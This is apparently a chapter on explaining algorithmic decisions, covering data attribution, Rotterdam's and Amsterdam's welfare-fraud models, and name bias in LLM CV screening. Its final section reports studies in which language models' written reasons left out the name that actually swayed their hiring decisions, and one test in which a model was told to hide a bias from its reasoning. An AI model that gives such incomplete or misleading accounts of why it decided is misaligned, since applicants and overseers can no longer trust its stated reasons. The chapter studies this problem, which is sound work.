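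MAGIC (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) estimates how one particular model would have turned out if its training records had been different. It fixes the model's starting weights and the order of the records, then works backwards through every step of training to calculate how the weight given to each record affected the final prediction. When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random sets of 1% of the records from an image model's training data, the correlation between predicted and actual losses was 0.96, compared with 0.25 for earlier methods. For a language model with about two billion parameters, it was 0.97, while the earlier methods did no better than guessing.

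Part of that gap may arise because the earlier methods are designed to predict the average over runs. The tests also removed records at random, whereas a student would present a set chosen because removing it flips her grade, and the estimate could be less accurate for such a set. Accuracy falls when 20% of the records are removed, and some training procedures need adjusting before the method works. Explaining each prediction takes three to five times as much computing as training the model, which may be acceptable for one appeal but not for every student in a school system.

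Mlodozeniec, Reid and colleagues (2025), in *Distributional Training Data Attribution*, argue that attribution should aim to predict the whole distribution of results over training runs. In an artificial example, they found one record whose removal shifted the average most and another whose removal barely shifted it but made the results much more uncertain. The second record behaves like essay Q. In a set of handwritten digits, they also found records whose removal would make retraining results more consistent, with little change in the average.

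Tests of single records often give disappointing results, partly because one record in a large dataset has a tiny effect compared with the variation between training runs. If removing an essay raised a score by 0.1 on average and the standard deviation between runs was 2, a school would need over 6,000 runs with the essay and as many without it to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level. A method that estimated the effect correctly could therefore still show almost no correlation with the results from a handful of retrained models.

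Influence scores also vary between training runs. In *F-INE*, Panda, Tarsadiya and colleagues (2025) trained a network twice on the same digits, changing only the order of the first two examples of one class. Existing methods gave one of those examples a high influence score when it came early in training and a much lower one when it came later. They propose a statistical test of influence. A record is influential if the results with it and without it differ by more than chance would explain, and its score is the distance between two bell curves, measured in standard deviations. Essay P would score 1.5. Essay Q changes the width of the curve without moving it, so no single number of this kind describes its effect.

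Panda and colleagues tested the method on a language model after adding 50 training records slanted against Joe Biden. It ranked more than 60% of those records among the most influential fifth, compared with 44% for an existing method, and its scores varied less across three training runs. Finding planted records is easier than explaining a grade, because the records were all planted for the same purpose.

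### Graders that choose their own training data

So far, removing one record has left the others unchanged, but it can also change which records are collected later. Suppose the grader sends an essay to a teacher whenever its confidence is low, then learns from the teacher's grade. An early training essay with a mistaken grade lowers its confidence on essays like the student's, so it sends several of them to a teacher and learns to grade them well. Removing the early essay while keeping all the later ones improves the grader. But if the grader also selects the later essays again, it may never send any like the student's to a teacher and end up worse.

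Rege (2026), in *Data Attribution in Adaptive Learning*, calls the first calculation replay and the second intervention, and proves that their results can have opposite signs even in a system that learns over just two rounds. In general, an analyst can't work out the result of intervention from replay alone, however many imagined sequences of later data they try. They also need to know how a changed model would have changed the data it collected, which they can work out if the model affects the data only through its own choices and the rule behind those choices is known. The difference between the two results becomes small when the model learns in small enough steps.

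Company X's hiring model also helps choose its own training data, since only the people it accepts can become records later.

### Repeated and missing records

Lists of influential records can mislead when records resemble one another. Suppose the toy grader's training set contains a second copy of the 400-word essay. The student's predicted grade is then 5.41. Removing both copies raises it by 3.25 points. Removing only one raises it by 0.59, so adding the two copies' individual effects gives about 1.2 points and understates their joint effect.

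Tailor, Felicioni and Ciosek (2026), in *A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution*, criticise methods that add up the scores of single records because those methods ignore interactions between records. They instead score a whole set by how much more uncertain the prediction would be without it. This avoids choosing near-copies that add little to one another. But in the version they use, the score depends on the texts of the training essays and not on their grades, so an essay would get the same score whether its grade was right or badly mistaken. The method is sensible for finding which essays inform a prediction, but it can't show a student which grades to dispute.

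There may also be no short list of deciding records. *LMD3* (2024) points out that attribution work assumes a small part of the training data accounts for a given behaviour. It drops this assumption and analyses the training data as a whole. The essay results give some support to this caution, since the search found no set for most essays.

A list of the most influential training records can't include records that are missing from the training set. If the set has no essays by students who learned English late, such a student may get a poor grade that wouldn't change if a few records were removed, but might change if 200 well-graded essays by similar students were added. Influence functions can estimate the effect of adding a record, by making ε positive, but somebody has to supply the essay and its grade first. The question is then about the make-up of the training set, and answering it requires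 new data or at least a comparison between groups. The same is true when officials' past choices of whom to check determined who is in the records.

In the toy example, the 400-word essay may deserve its 6 points, but it is the only long essay in the training data. If the school deletes it, the student gets 8.67 points, but the model would also predict 11.6 out of 10 for the deleted essay. Adding more long essays would be a better remedy, regardless of how it affected her grade.

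### What the student can do with the answer

A flipping set is strong evidence for her if its grades are wrong. Its existence alone proves little, because the relabelling result suggests that a small change to the labels can flip anyone's grade. She needs independent evidence that the recorded grades in the set are wrong. The school could mix those essays with randomly chosen training essays and ask teachers to grade them all without knowing which were which. If the teachers disagreed with the recorded grades more often for the essays in her set than for the random ones, the school would have a reason to correct those grades and retrain.

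For an essay, a simpler remedy is usually to have a teacher read it. The cyclist essay's author would have got an A that way without seeing anyone else's work. Training data matter more in cases like Nora's, because nobody can check how long she would have stayed, and the quality of past records is one of the few things she could dispute.

The computation required is a weak excuse for refusing to search for the training records that decided a grade. The second algorithm, with logistic regression, took less than five minutes to search for sets for all 1,298 test essays. On a much larger scale, Li, Le and colleagues (2026), in *LoRIF*, applied influence functions to a language model with 70 billion parameters and 3.8 million training examples. They store a compressed gradient for each example to avoid recalculating it for every new query. They also note that different families of attribution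 methods answer different questions, so a company that supplies a list should state which family it used.

Giving the student access to the training records is harder, because they belong to other people. The European ruling in CK's case lets a court or data protection authority look at such records first, and the same arrangement could work here. An independent examiner could check the records and tell the student how many of the essays were graded wrongly, without showing her the essays.

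Correcting the records also changes the model for everyone. The new model might give this student an A but lower another student's A, even though nobody had complained about that essay. The school would then have to decide whether to regrade every essay or only the first student's.

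## A welfare recipient in Rotterdam: every question put to one real system

Outsiders can seldom answer all five of Nora's questions about a system in real use, because they lack the formula, the training records or both. The Dutch city of Rotterdam used a model to help decide which people on welfare to investigate. Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, and the magazine WIRED obtained nearly everything needed to answer the questions for this model: the code, the trained model and the training data.

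Reporters spent about two years getting access to Rotterdam's system. Lighthouse Reports' *Unprecedented experiment on welfare surveillance algorithm reveals discrimination* (2023) describes more than 100 records requests in a dozen countries. Of the dozens of cities the reporters contacted, only Rotterdam shared its code, and it handed over the model when it faced possible court action. The city refused to release the training data for privacy reasons and sent charts of each variable instead, but the file behind the charts accidentally included the actual rows of data, without names. The reporters never got the labels showing which people investigators had found breaking the rules. According to Feathers, in *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms*, American reporters usually get much less because agencies cite trade secrets.

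The consulting firm Accenture helped build the model. Rotterdam began using it in 2017, took over its development in 2018 and paused its use in 2021. The model gave each of about 30,000 welfare recipients a score between 0 and 1, based on 315 inputs. The city ranked them by score and typically investigated 1,000 to 1,500 of those with the highest scores. The model consists of 500 small decision trees, each with up to nine yes-or-no tests. Training used the records of 12,707 people whom the city had already investigated. It added the trees one at a time, each correcting errors left by the earlier ones.

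Some investigations were only document checks. In others, officials visited people's homes, where they reportedly looked through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors could cost people part or all of their benefits.

### Changing one person's inputs

*This Algorithm Could Ruin Your Life* (Pulitzer Center, 2023) describes the case of Pepita Ceelie, a chronically ill woman of 61. The city investigated her in 2015 and again in 2021, after the model flagged her. The second time, she had to explain why her brother had sent her €150 for her sixtieth birthday. Neither investigation found any wrongdoing.

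The reporters' team built a form that runs the city's model. Ceelie started with an imaginary person who had average values for everything, then entered her own details one by one.

| Detail entered | Score afterwards |
|---|---|
| None | 0.3483 |
| No plan for finding work | 0.4174 |
| 20 years in the same home | 0.3891 |
| Home outside central Rotterdam | Just over 0.4 |
| Female instead of male | 0.5123 |
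| An adult son and a divorce (final score) | 0.643 |

This answers the causal question, though the size of each step depends on what she had already entered. Changing the gender added about 0.1 to her score. When Lighthouse Reports made the same change for everyone in the training data, the average rise was less than 0.02. Both figures are correct because the effect of gender depends on a person's other entries. In a decision tree, men and women can go down different branches and face different tests. A letter giving Ceelie the average effect of being a woman would have greatly understated the effect in her case.

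Her final score is still only an estimate of the score the city used. She could hardly have known what her file contained for all 315 inputs, which included caseworkers' opinions of her.

A man called Oran in the same article also wanted to know why the city had investigated him. He requested his data and learned that his postcode, a history of depression and social workers' assessments had contributed to a score in the top 15%. But the city had picked him in a check on single men, not through the algorithm. The question "Why did the algorithm flag me?" therefore had a false presupposition, in Bromberger's sense, and he could not have known this without his file.

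The reporters also invented two people, Sara and Yusef, by changing the details of a typical 30-year-old man born in Rotterdam. WIRED's *Inside the Suspicion Machine* (2023) shows how their ranks changed on a list of 30,000 people, where those ranked above 27,000 risked an investigation. The man starts at 16,815. The reporters estimated the list by drawing scores from a bell curve, using the average and spread the city had given them. We can therefore convert changes in rank back into changes in score, measured in standard deviations.

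| Change | Places moved up | Rise in score |
|---|---|---|
| Sara: female | 4,542 | 0.41 |
| Sara: two children | 2,134 | 0.22 |
| Sara: single after a long relationship | 3,267 | 0.45 |
| Sara: trouble paying bills | 1,959 | 0.48 |
| Yusef: a migrant who speaks Arabic and not Dutch | 3,396 | 0.30 |
| Yusef: roommates, in a mostly migrant area | 5,245 | 0.58 |
| Yusef: caseworker doubts he will find work | 3,290 | 0.70 |

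Both end above 28,700. The last change for each person moves them the fewest places but raises their score the most. Scores cluster in the middle of a bell curve, so a small rise there moves a person past many others, while the same rise near the top moves them past few. Sara's money problems raised her score more than her gender did, but someone who saw only the places would think the opposite.

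### Which groups scored high

Lighthouse Reports compared groups in two ways. First, they compared the scores of groups in the unaltered training data, such as women and men. Then they made two copies of the whole dataset, set everyone to "female" in one and "male" in the other, and compared the scores. The first comparison answers the correlational question and the second the causal one.

For parents, the two answers differ greatly. Parents were 1.7 times as common in the top tenth of scores as in the data overall. When the reporters changed the data so that everyone had one child, the share of people in the top tenth was only 1.09 times the expected share. Most of the association therefore came from other things parents tend to have in common, such as having been in a relationship.

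For gender, the correlation understated the effect. Women's scores were on average 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender made a difference of nearly 0.02, because women's other characteristics tended to lower their scores. When the reporters repeated the tests on artificial records that imitated the real ones, men were slightly more likely than women to be in the high-risk group, even though being female still raised a person's score. An analyst who knew only each person's score and gender might have concluded that the model disadvantaged men.

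Changing one column can create impossible records, such as a parent with no children. The reporters found more than 130 dependencies between columns and changed the linked entries together. Some unlikely combinations remained, including people over 60 with young children.

### What a high score predicted

The statistical question is about what the city wanted to predict. Gemeente Rotterdam's *Rapport project analytics uitkeringsfraude* (2018), the project team's report, says that the model ranks people by the chance that something is unlawful about their benefit. People on welfare must report changes in their finances and living situation, and many do not understand how. The training label was the same for an honest mistake as for deliberate deception. In a government answer to the Tweede Kamer (2021), the lower house of parliament, the city replied to critics that the algorithm estimates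 the risk of fraud and does not detect it. Even "risk of fraud" is too narrow, since many of the cases the model learned from need not have involved any intent to deceive.

In a 2017 pilot, investigators ended or reclaimed benefits in about 40% of high-scoring cases, compared with 30% in a control group. They ended 22% of the 151 benefits they examined in the high-scoring group and 9% in the control group. The project team concluded that the model worked and could save about €2 million a year.

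WIRED quotes Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher at the company Hugging Face, who looked at a later evaluation and called the model "essentially random guessing". The pilot results suggest that this is an exaggeration. But an internal evaluation found the model only 50% more accurate than choosing people at random, and about 21% of people checked at random had broken a rule. If "more accurate" refers to the share of investigations that found something, that share would be about 32%, and most people the model flagged would, like Ceelie, have done nothing wrong.

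### How past investigations became training records

The city had chosen people to investigate in several ways. Some were random choices, some followed anonymous tips, and some came from themed checks, for example on all the men in one postcode. About half the people in the training data had broken a rule, far more than in the random checks. We can write the effect of this selection in terms of odds:

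$$\frac{P(y\mid x,s)}{P(\bar y\mid x,s)}=\frac{P(y\mid x)}{P(\bar y\mid x)}\times\frac{P(s\mid x,y)}{P(s\mid x,\bar y)}$$

Here y means that a person broke a rule, ȳ that they did not, x stands for their features, and s means that the city investigated them. The left side is what a model can learn from investigated people. The first factor on the right is the true odds for people with those features. The second is how many times more likely the city was to investigate rule-breakers than other people with the same features. Rule-breakers made up 50% of the people in the records and 21% of those in the random checks, so this factor is nearly 4 overall.

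If rule-breakers were four times as likely as other people to be investigated in every group, all the scores would be too high but the ranking would not change, and Rotterdam used only the ranking. The ranking goes wrong when this factor differs between groups. Suppose 20% of men and 20% of women break a rule. The city picks men at random, so 20% of the men in its records are rule-breakers. It investigates women after tips, which make rule-breakers four times as likely as other women to be chosen, so 50% of the women in its records are rule-breakers. A model trained on these records would rank women above men, although both groups break the rule at the same rate.

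WIRED describes a similar imaginary case. Nobody outside the city can tell whether anything like it happened, because officials declined to say how they had selected each person. They could check Ceelie's case by retraining the model only on people chosen at random and seeing whether her score stayed high. The smaller dataset would make the new score less precise, so they would have to repeat the training several times. Finding the individual records that determined her score would also require the missing labels.

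Gemeente.nu, a Dutch trade site for local government, says it would have been more correct to train the model on all welfare recipients. But the city does not know whether people it never investigated have broken a rule. A large random sample would solve the same problem.

Only 52 of the 12,707 people in the records were under 27, when about 880 would have been if the records had matched the city's welfare population. Yet age influenced the score more than any other input, and young people got the highest scores. WIRED calls the sample of young people so small that it was effectively useless. That criticism is fair for the scores of people in their early twenties, who probably often shared a branch with somewhat older people and got the same values. But the small sample doesn't explain why scores also fell with each further ten years of age. Ceelie's age probably lowered her score, so the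 shortage of young people is unlikely to be why she was flagged.

The project team had also noticed that many features in the first dataset had values only from after the investigation. A model could have "predicted" a violation from changes that the investigation itself had caused. The team requested older data to avoid this and received 44 tables covering about 80,000 people, but no good description of their contents.

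### How a life became 315 numbers

Kasirzadeh holds that choosing the features already involves a judgment about what matters about a person. Rotterdam's features included the length of a person's last romantic relationship, whether they played sports and how often they had emailed the city. According to WIRED, 54 of the 315 features came from caseworkers' subjective assessments, such as how well someone could influence others.

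Caseworkers could also write comments. The model received a 1 if a field contained a comment and a 0 if it was blank, so a note praising a person's ambition had the same effect as one criticizing their lack of it. The manual for caseworkers did not mention that the algorithm used their notes, so they had no reason to think a comment could change a person's score.

A blank field could also affect the score. Lighthouse Reports found that people with poor Dutch were less likely to have comments in fields such as "attitude", and that this slightly raised the score of the migrant it had invented. A blank became a 0 whether the caseworker had nothing to add or had been unable to hold a proper conversation with the person.

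About 20 inputs covered how well a person spoke, wrote and understood Dutch, and whether they had met the legal language requirement. When the reporters set everyone's Dutch to poor, people were 2.2 times as likely to be in the high-risk group as when everyone's Dutch was set to good. The model had no input for ethnicity or place of birth, but the language inputs carried some of the same information and were the closest it had to ethnicity.

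Another column used a number for each of 265 languages. About half the people had a 0, and the city told the reporters that it did not know what 0 meant. People with a 0 were still over-represented among the high scores. A decision tree also splits numbers at a cut-off, so languages with neighbouring numbers are likely to end up on the same branch even if their speakers have nothing else in common. The city avoided this problem with districts by giving each one its own yes-or-no column.

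Several of the model's columns described family life. Whether a person was single hardly affected the score, but the number of days in their current or last relationship did. Of the combinations the reporters tried for Sara, the highest score went to a woman with children, a two-year relationship and 500 days of financial difficulty. Ceelie's son counted against her even though he was an adult and lived elsewhere. "What does he have to do with this?" she asked. The model's output shows that he raised her score, but she was asking why the city had a column for him at all.

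*Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State* (Van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, 2025) argues that such columns continue an older habit of judging mothers and migrants by how far their families depart from an ideal. Dutch officials took an interest in recipients' relationships long before they used algorithms. In 1984 a welfare office cut off Albine Grumböck, a divorced mother of three, because a neighbour who worked there had recorded a male friend's visits, but she won in court.

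Van Schie and her co-authors argue that the city could have found the model's biases before deployment by studying its categories and their history. Such a study would have drawn attention to the columns on gender, language and motherhood, but it could not have shown how much each one mattered. Someone reading the list would probably have worried about the column for being single, which had little effect, before the one that counted days.

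### Why leaving things out can be fair

A city could reply that every rule has to simplify. Welfare law itself is based mostly on a person's income, savings and household, which makes it possible to treat people in the same position alike. A caseworker who considered the whole person would still have to decide what mattered, and that decision would be harder for others to inspect. Some of the columns that sound intrusive are also legally relevant, since the amount a person may receive depends partly on whom they live with.

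This is a good defence of leaving things out, but it does not justify including a comments column that showed only that a caseworker had written something, not what they wrote. Nor does it justify using a language code that nobody could explain. The city could have removed both columns and still had a rule that treated like cases alike.

In *Risicoprofilering heronderzoek bijstandsuitkering*, El Aazani, Dechesne and colleagues (2023) tried to decide which simplifications are acceptable. As an independent committee for the Dutch organisation Algorithm Audit, they considered 17 features from the Rotterdam case. They accepted six, including age, missed appointments and living with a partner or housemate. They rejected eleven, including gender, postcode, number of children, visits to a psychologist and assertiveness. They also ruled out comment fields, because a 1 or 0 does not preserve the meaning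 of a note. They argued that profiles drawn up by experts by hand need the same scrutiny.

For some features, the committee's answer depends on what happens to the people selected. Poor literacy can indicate that someone is likely to make mistakes on a form, but it is also a proxy for origin. The committee therefore finds it more acceptable to use literacy to offer help than to choose whom to subject to a stressful investigation. The committee's approval of age shows a limit of judging features one at a time. Age may be reasonable to consider, but the model had very few young people to learn from, and the committee had deliberately left data quality out of its advice.

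They also concluded that Rotterdam's kind of model is too complex to explain to citizens, because the city could justify a selection only with statistics about hundreds of trees. They would prefer a simple statement that a person was between two ages and had a certain living arrangement. But Ceelie could follow what happened when she changed her details without knowing anything about the trees. With a model this complex, it is easier to show what would have changed one person's score than to state the model's rule in advance.

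### What Rotterdam and Accenture said

The city accepted the reporters' main findings and said it had reached similar conclusions in its own tests. It had changed the selection of variables four times before it stopped using the model. It agreed that the language variables were an unacceptable proxy for a migrant background, but pointed out that some people born in the Netherlands also have poor literacy. Annemarie de Rotte, the director of its income department, said that human consultants always assessed the people the model flagged and decided what happened to their benefits. That matters to anyone whose benefits were at stake, but it does not explain why the city chose to investigate Ceelie.

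Accenture told WIRED that it had delivered a "startup model" and passed it to the city when its contract ended in 2018. It declined to comment on the past lack of transparency.

The city's own auditor had criticised the project before the reporters published their analysis. Rekenkamer Rotterdam's *gekleurde technologie*, the 2021 report that preceded the pause, found that nobody could trace how the city had made its ethical choices. Citizens also had no good way to see what part the algorithm had played in their selection. The city accepted all six of the auditor's recommendations.

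By March 2023, Rotterdam was randomly choosing people to investigate and working on a new model. The auditor later published a second, milder report on the city's algorithms. According to Gemeente.nu, the auditor identified more than 60 that might be risky and said elected politicians should settle the ethical questions the city had left to officials.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam tried to avoid Rotterdam's mistakes with Smart Check, a model for deciding which new welfare applications needed investigation. It was an explainable boosting machine, the kind of model Caruana and his colleagues used for pneumonia, so people could see how much each feature added to a score. It used only 15 features, including an applicant's assets, previous applications and number of addresses, and left out gender, nationality and age.

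The Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam’s High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) describes how a council of welfare recipients and their advocates influenced this choice. The city reduced the number of features and dropped age after hearing from the council. It still opposed the project, arguing that scoring everyone was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

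An applicant could have received a good answer to the causal question, but it would have told her little about the training records, which came from 3,400 past investigations. The records were labelled by whether a case had been "investigation worthy", which the city admitted was open to subjective interpretation. If caseworkers had wrongly applied that label more often to one group, the model could have learned their mistakes, and its curves would still have been easy to read.

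The first tests found that the model wrongly flagged applicants without Dutch nationality more often than those with it. Lighthouse Reports gives figures from the original model that show how the result depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
| Wrongly flagged, of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
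| Wrongly flagged, of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By the last measure, the model was less reliable for Dutch applicants. The city chose the second measure because it wanted different groups to bear an equal share of mistaken investigations. To reduce the gap, it changed the weight of each past case in training. It gave cases that had needed investigation less weight if the person had a non-Western nationality and more if the person had a Western one, and did the reverse for the other cases. The retrained model still had no nationality column, so nationality was not a cause in the model. But the city had used nationality to shape the model, and an applicant could not have discovered this from the 15 features.

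In tests, the new weights removed most of the gap. The city then ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the model in a 2023 pilot. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had, but was no better at finding cases that needed investigation. The errors also shifted, with women now 22% more likely than men to be wrongly flagged, and Dutch applicants more likely than others.

The city had set the cut-off at 0.56, which may explain why the model flagged so many people. More than half of the training cases were "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers normally flagged about 7% of people. Suppose that 7% of applicants needed investigation, and that the training cases differed from new applications only in having a higher share of such people. Someone who scored 0.56 would then have about a 9% chance of needing investigation. The higher share in the training data affects a fixed cut-off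 but would not have changed Rotterdam's ranking.

A higher cut-off would have reduced the number of investigations, but it would not explain why the errors had moved to different groups. The applicants in the pilot may have differed from those in the earlier tests, and with so few applications, some of the change could be due to chance. The feature weights could not settle this, because they show how the model calculated each score, not which scores were wrong.

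Amsterdam stopped the pilot in November 2023. The project manager, Paul de Koning, had wanted about another year to improve the model. By March 2025, the city's welfare policy adviser, Harry Bodaar, said the city would not use AI to assess welfare applicants again. It has returned to caseworkers. In the city's own earlier analysis, caseworkers had wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than others. An applicant can ask a caseworker for reasons, but nobody can rerun the caseworker's decision with one detail changed. The city promised a report on human bias in the process but had postponed it several times by June 2025.

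## A job application read by a language model: stated reasons and actual causes

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, can give reasons as a caseworker can, and anyone with access can rerun it, as with Rotterdam's model. An employer can give it a CV and a job description and ask in the same message whether to interview the candidate and for what reasons. Researchers can then change one detail of the CV and compare the effect on the model's answer with the reasons it gave.

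Suppose company X replaces its old model with a language model. The old model had a single column for Nora, so anyone could list everything that might affect her result. The new one reads her whole CV as text. Her name, her college, the layout or the tone of one sentence might affect the answer, and nobody has a complete list of the possible influences. The new model's developer, not company X, trained it to predict the next word in a vast collection of general text, and then to follow instructions. This training did not involve the company's ten former employees and was not designed to measure how long anyone stays in a job.

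### Changing the name on a CV

*Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested eight models on 111 CVs from IT workers, changing the name and pronouns to suggest a Black or White, male or female candidate. Every prompt included one of four versions of an instruction not to discriminate. The instruction worked in a bare prompt, where the four open models, whose internals anyone can download, had race gaps in interview rates of about 2 percentage points or less.

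The researchers then added details that a real employer might include, such as the company's name, its locations and a description of its culture from its careers page. The gap for one model, Mistral Small 24B, rose from 2 points to 11. The largest gaps were about 12 points, and they consistently favoured Black candidates over White ones and women over men. Karvonen and Marks suspected that the passages about diversity in Meta's description of itself were causing the gaps, but gaps of similar size remained after they deleted those passages.

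Small changes to the prompt had effects that would have been hard to guess. With Meta's description and one-word answers, GPT-4o, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Flash had race gaps of 6 to 9 points. Asking for a sentence or two of reasoning before the answer removed the gaps, and adding an instruction to accept only the top 10% of candidates brought them back. (Claude 4 Sonnet rejected almost everyone under that instruction, so an older Claude model took its place.)

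Removing names from the CVs would not have been enough to prevent racial bias. When Karvonen and Marks gave models anonymous CVs that listed membership of a college's alumni network, the models favoured candidates from Howard and Morehouse, which are historically Black, over those from Georgetown and Emory.

*Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026) covered more models but allowed only "yes" or "no" as an answer. The study gave 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real entry-level jobs, with only the name differing within each pair. GPT-3.5-turbo, from 2023, answered "yes" 2.12 percentage points more often for candidates with White names. Every later model either showed no clear gap or favoured candidates with Black names, by up to 3.01 points. GPT-5.4-mini, from March 2026, showed no clear gap by race or gender.

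These averages don't show most of what happens to individual applicants. The table shows how often a model gave different answers for the two names in a pair. For the last two models, how these pairs split can be calculated from their number and the size of the gap.

| Model | Pairs with different answers | Yes only to the White name | Yes only to the Black name | Average gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
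| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 (5.8%) | 953 | 443 | 2.1 points for White names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,643 (15.2%) | about 1,460 | about 2,180 | 3.0 points for Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B | 547 (2.3%) | about 190 | about 350 | 0.7 points for Black names |

Changing the name altered Llama's decision in 15% of pairs. That is five times the average gap between Black and White names, because most of the changes cancelled out. The model favours Black names on average, but about 1,460 candidates would have done better with the White name. An applicant therefore needs the result for her own CV. Even that result would not isolate the effect of race, because swapping one White name for another might also have changed some decisions, and Gao and colleagues do not report that comparison.

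It is also unclear what changing only the gender of a CV would involve. For *Before a Human Reads the Name*, Keita, Alhamadani and colleagues (2026) made twelve versions of each of 2,484 CVs, keeping work history, education and skills the same, and asked five models to estimate a salary. Every model gave the male versions higher estimates on average, by 0.98% to 2.82%. This doesn't contradict the interview results, since a model could favour women when choosing whom to interview and men when estimating pay. But the versions also differed in wording, so that a man might be called a "technical lead" where a woman was called a "people manager".

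In a smaller test on 300 CVs, Keita and colleagues used the same wording for both sexes. A man's name, title and pronouns raised the estimate in three of four models when they acted as an ordinary recruiter, but in only one when they acted as a senior expert. Where they could detect this effect, it accounted for roughly a third to three fifths of the gap, and the wording accounted for the rest. A regulator might want to count both effects, because people tend to describe men and women differently. Nora would want them measured separately, because she can rewrite a phrase like "people manager".

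### Reasons that leave out the name

In the tests that had shown clear gaps, Karvonen and Marks searched the written reasoning for mentions of race or gender and found none. They then examined Claude 4 Sonnet in a mode that writes out longer reasoning. It chose Black and female candidates for interview 10 to 11 percentage points more often, and its decision on 63 CVs changed with the name and pronouns. They found no acknowledgment of race or gender in the reasoning for any of the 63. If those cases were a random sample, the true rate of acknowledgment could still be as high as about 5%.

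One of the CVs came from a military IT specialist with some 20 years of experience. The candidate got an interview under the name Tamika Williams, with the explanation that she was "interview-worthy despite some format issues". The same CV was rejected under the name Todd Baker, and the stated reasons included its "outdated resume format". Each explanation makes sense on its own, but Todd might change the layout without learning that another name would have got him the interview.

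The reason he received may still have been partly true. A language model produces one word at a time, and each word depends on the text so far, so reasoning written before the answer can affect the answer. If deleting the remark about the format would have turned Todd's "no" into a "yes", the remark was a cause of his rejection. But the name may have determined whether the model treated the format as a small flaw or a serious one. The name would then have affected the answer through the reasoning, as asthma affected survival through intensive care, and someone who read only the reasoning would miss the name's influence.

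If company X asks the model for reasons after the decision, the explanation it gets can't have affected that decision. The model takes in the CV and its own "no" and produces an explanation to go with them. Whether or not a model can have reasons, this explanation is a second output, separate from the decision. It couldn't by itself establish the procedure "actually applied", which CK is entitled to know under European law.

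A stated reason does supply a hypothesis to test. *Position: It's Time to Optimize LLMs for Self-Consistency* (2026) describes one way to test it, by changing the factors given as decisive and checking whether the answer changes as the reasoning implies. For Todd, that means improving the format and running the model again. If the answer is still "no", the format was not decisive. If it becomes "yes", the format was decisive, but the reasoning may still have left out the name, so the company has to test the name as well. No short explanation can mention everything that would have changed the answer, but an applicant would very much want to know if race was a factor, so leaving it out makes the explanation misleading.

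### How often reasoning mentions the cause

In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated the search for such omissions. A language model reads 30 applications and proposes factors that might affect the decisions. Software then adds or removes one factor at a time and compares the decisions. A factor counts as an uncited influence if it shifts decisions in one direction more than chance would explain and the reasoning cites it as a justification in at most 30% of the cases where the decision changed.

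On 1,336 applications for a software job, the method found influences of 3 to 5 points that the models did not cite. Five of the seven models favoured women, and five favoured people with Black-sounding names. One model, QwQ-32B, also preferred candidates who spoke Spanish, although the job description did not ask for it. When the researchers told a model to apply a bias without mentioning it in its reasoning, the method detected 85% of these biases. The method can't find a factor that nobody has proposed.

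One of the seven models, Grok 4.1 Fast, discussed applicants' backgrounds much more openly than the others. It mentioned one race-related factor in 67.5% of its answers, compared with 6% for GPT-4.1. But on loan applications, Grok sometimes called a person's background irrelevant, and the method counted this as citing it. The background may have affected the decision anyway, so mentioning it would not necessarily have given the applicant a true explanation.

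Reasoning is more complete when the influence is an obvious hint. In *Lie to Me* (2026), 12 reasoning models answered questions that came with hints. The hints influenced 10,276 answers, and the reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of them. The rate ranged across models from 39.7% to 89.9%. A second scoring method raised the top model's rate to 97.6% and lowered another's from 81.0% to 71.9%, so small differences between models mean little.

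Those rates are probably too optimistic for CVs. A model can easily mention a hint, which is a separate item, but acknowledging that a name mattered would mean admitting discrimination, which developers train models to avoid. Karvonen and Marks suggest another reason for the difference. A model may need the written steps to solve a hard problem, but it can easily produce a plausible case for or against almost any CV.

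*Do Models Know Why They Changed Their Mind?* (2026) examined cases in which a model gave opposite answers to the same question under two conditions. The reasoning for the two answers was still 96% as similar as when the answers agreed, and only GPT-4o's reasoning changed significantly along with its answer. A similarity score can miss one decisive sentence, but the result fits the case of Tamika and Todd, in which the model's explanations listed mostly the same strengths and weaknesses for both.

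A name can also influence a recruiter through a model that only summarises CVs. *Bias in the Tails* (2026) examined nearly a million summaries of 1,073 CVs under different names, and found that the summaries varied mainly in how they evaluated candidates, and much less in the facts they reported. Keita and colleagues found that short recommendations described women with more words for warmth and fewer for agency. Most of that difference followed the wording already in the CVs, and the name, title and pronouns alone rarely had a detectable effect. Their test measured averages over many CVs, which could hide large changes in a few.

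### Reading and editing the model's internal activity

For each word it reads, a language model computes long lists of numbers, called activations, in a series of layers. Karvonen and Marks averaged the activations for texts about Black people and for texts about White people, using invented scenarios unrelated to their CVs. After some rescaling, the difference between the two averages gives a direction, u, that goes with race. They then edited each list of activations, v, as the model read a CV:

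$$v'=v-\bigl(v\cdot u-b\bigr)\,u$$

Here v · u is the CV's position along the direction, and b is the midpoint between the two groups. If texts about Black people average 3 and texts about White people average 1, then b is 2. CVs at 3.4 and 0.9 both move to 2, and everything at right angles to this direction stays the same. Karvonen and Marks did the same for gender, in every layer.

After the edit, the gaps in the four open models were typically below 1 point and always below 2.5. The edit also reduced the gap between colleges, although the direction did not come from texts about colleges. This is good evidence that the colleges affected the decisions partly by signalling race. Adding "Morehouse" to a CV can show that the college matters, but not whether it matters because it signals race or because of its prestige or location.

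The edit may have removed more than race and gender. In the realistic prompts, one model's overall acceptance rate rose from 53.5% to 67.0%. Karvonen and Marks attribute such changes mainly to the correction of bias. But if the edit had only made the model treat everyone as midway between the groups, the new rate would probably have been between the groups' old rates, and a rise of 13.5 points seems too large for that. Accuracy on a general knowledge test also fell, by 0.1 to 3.7 points depending on the model.

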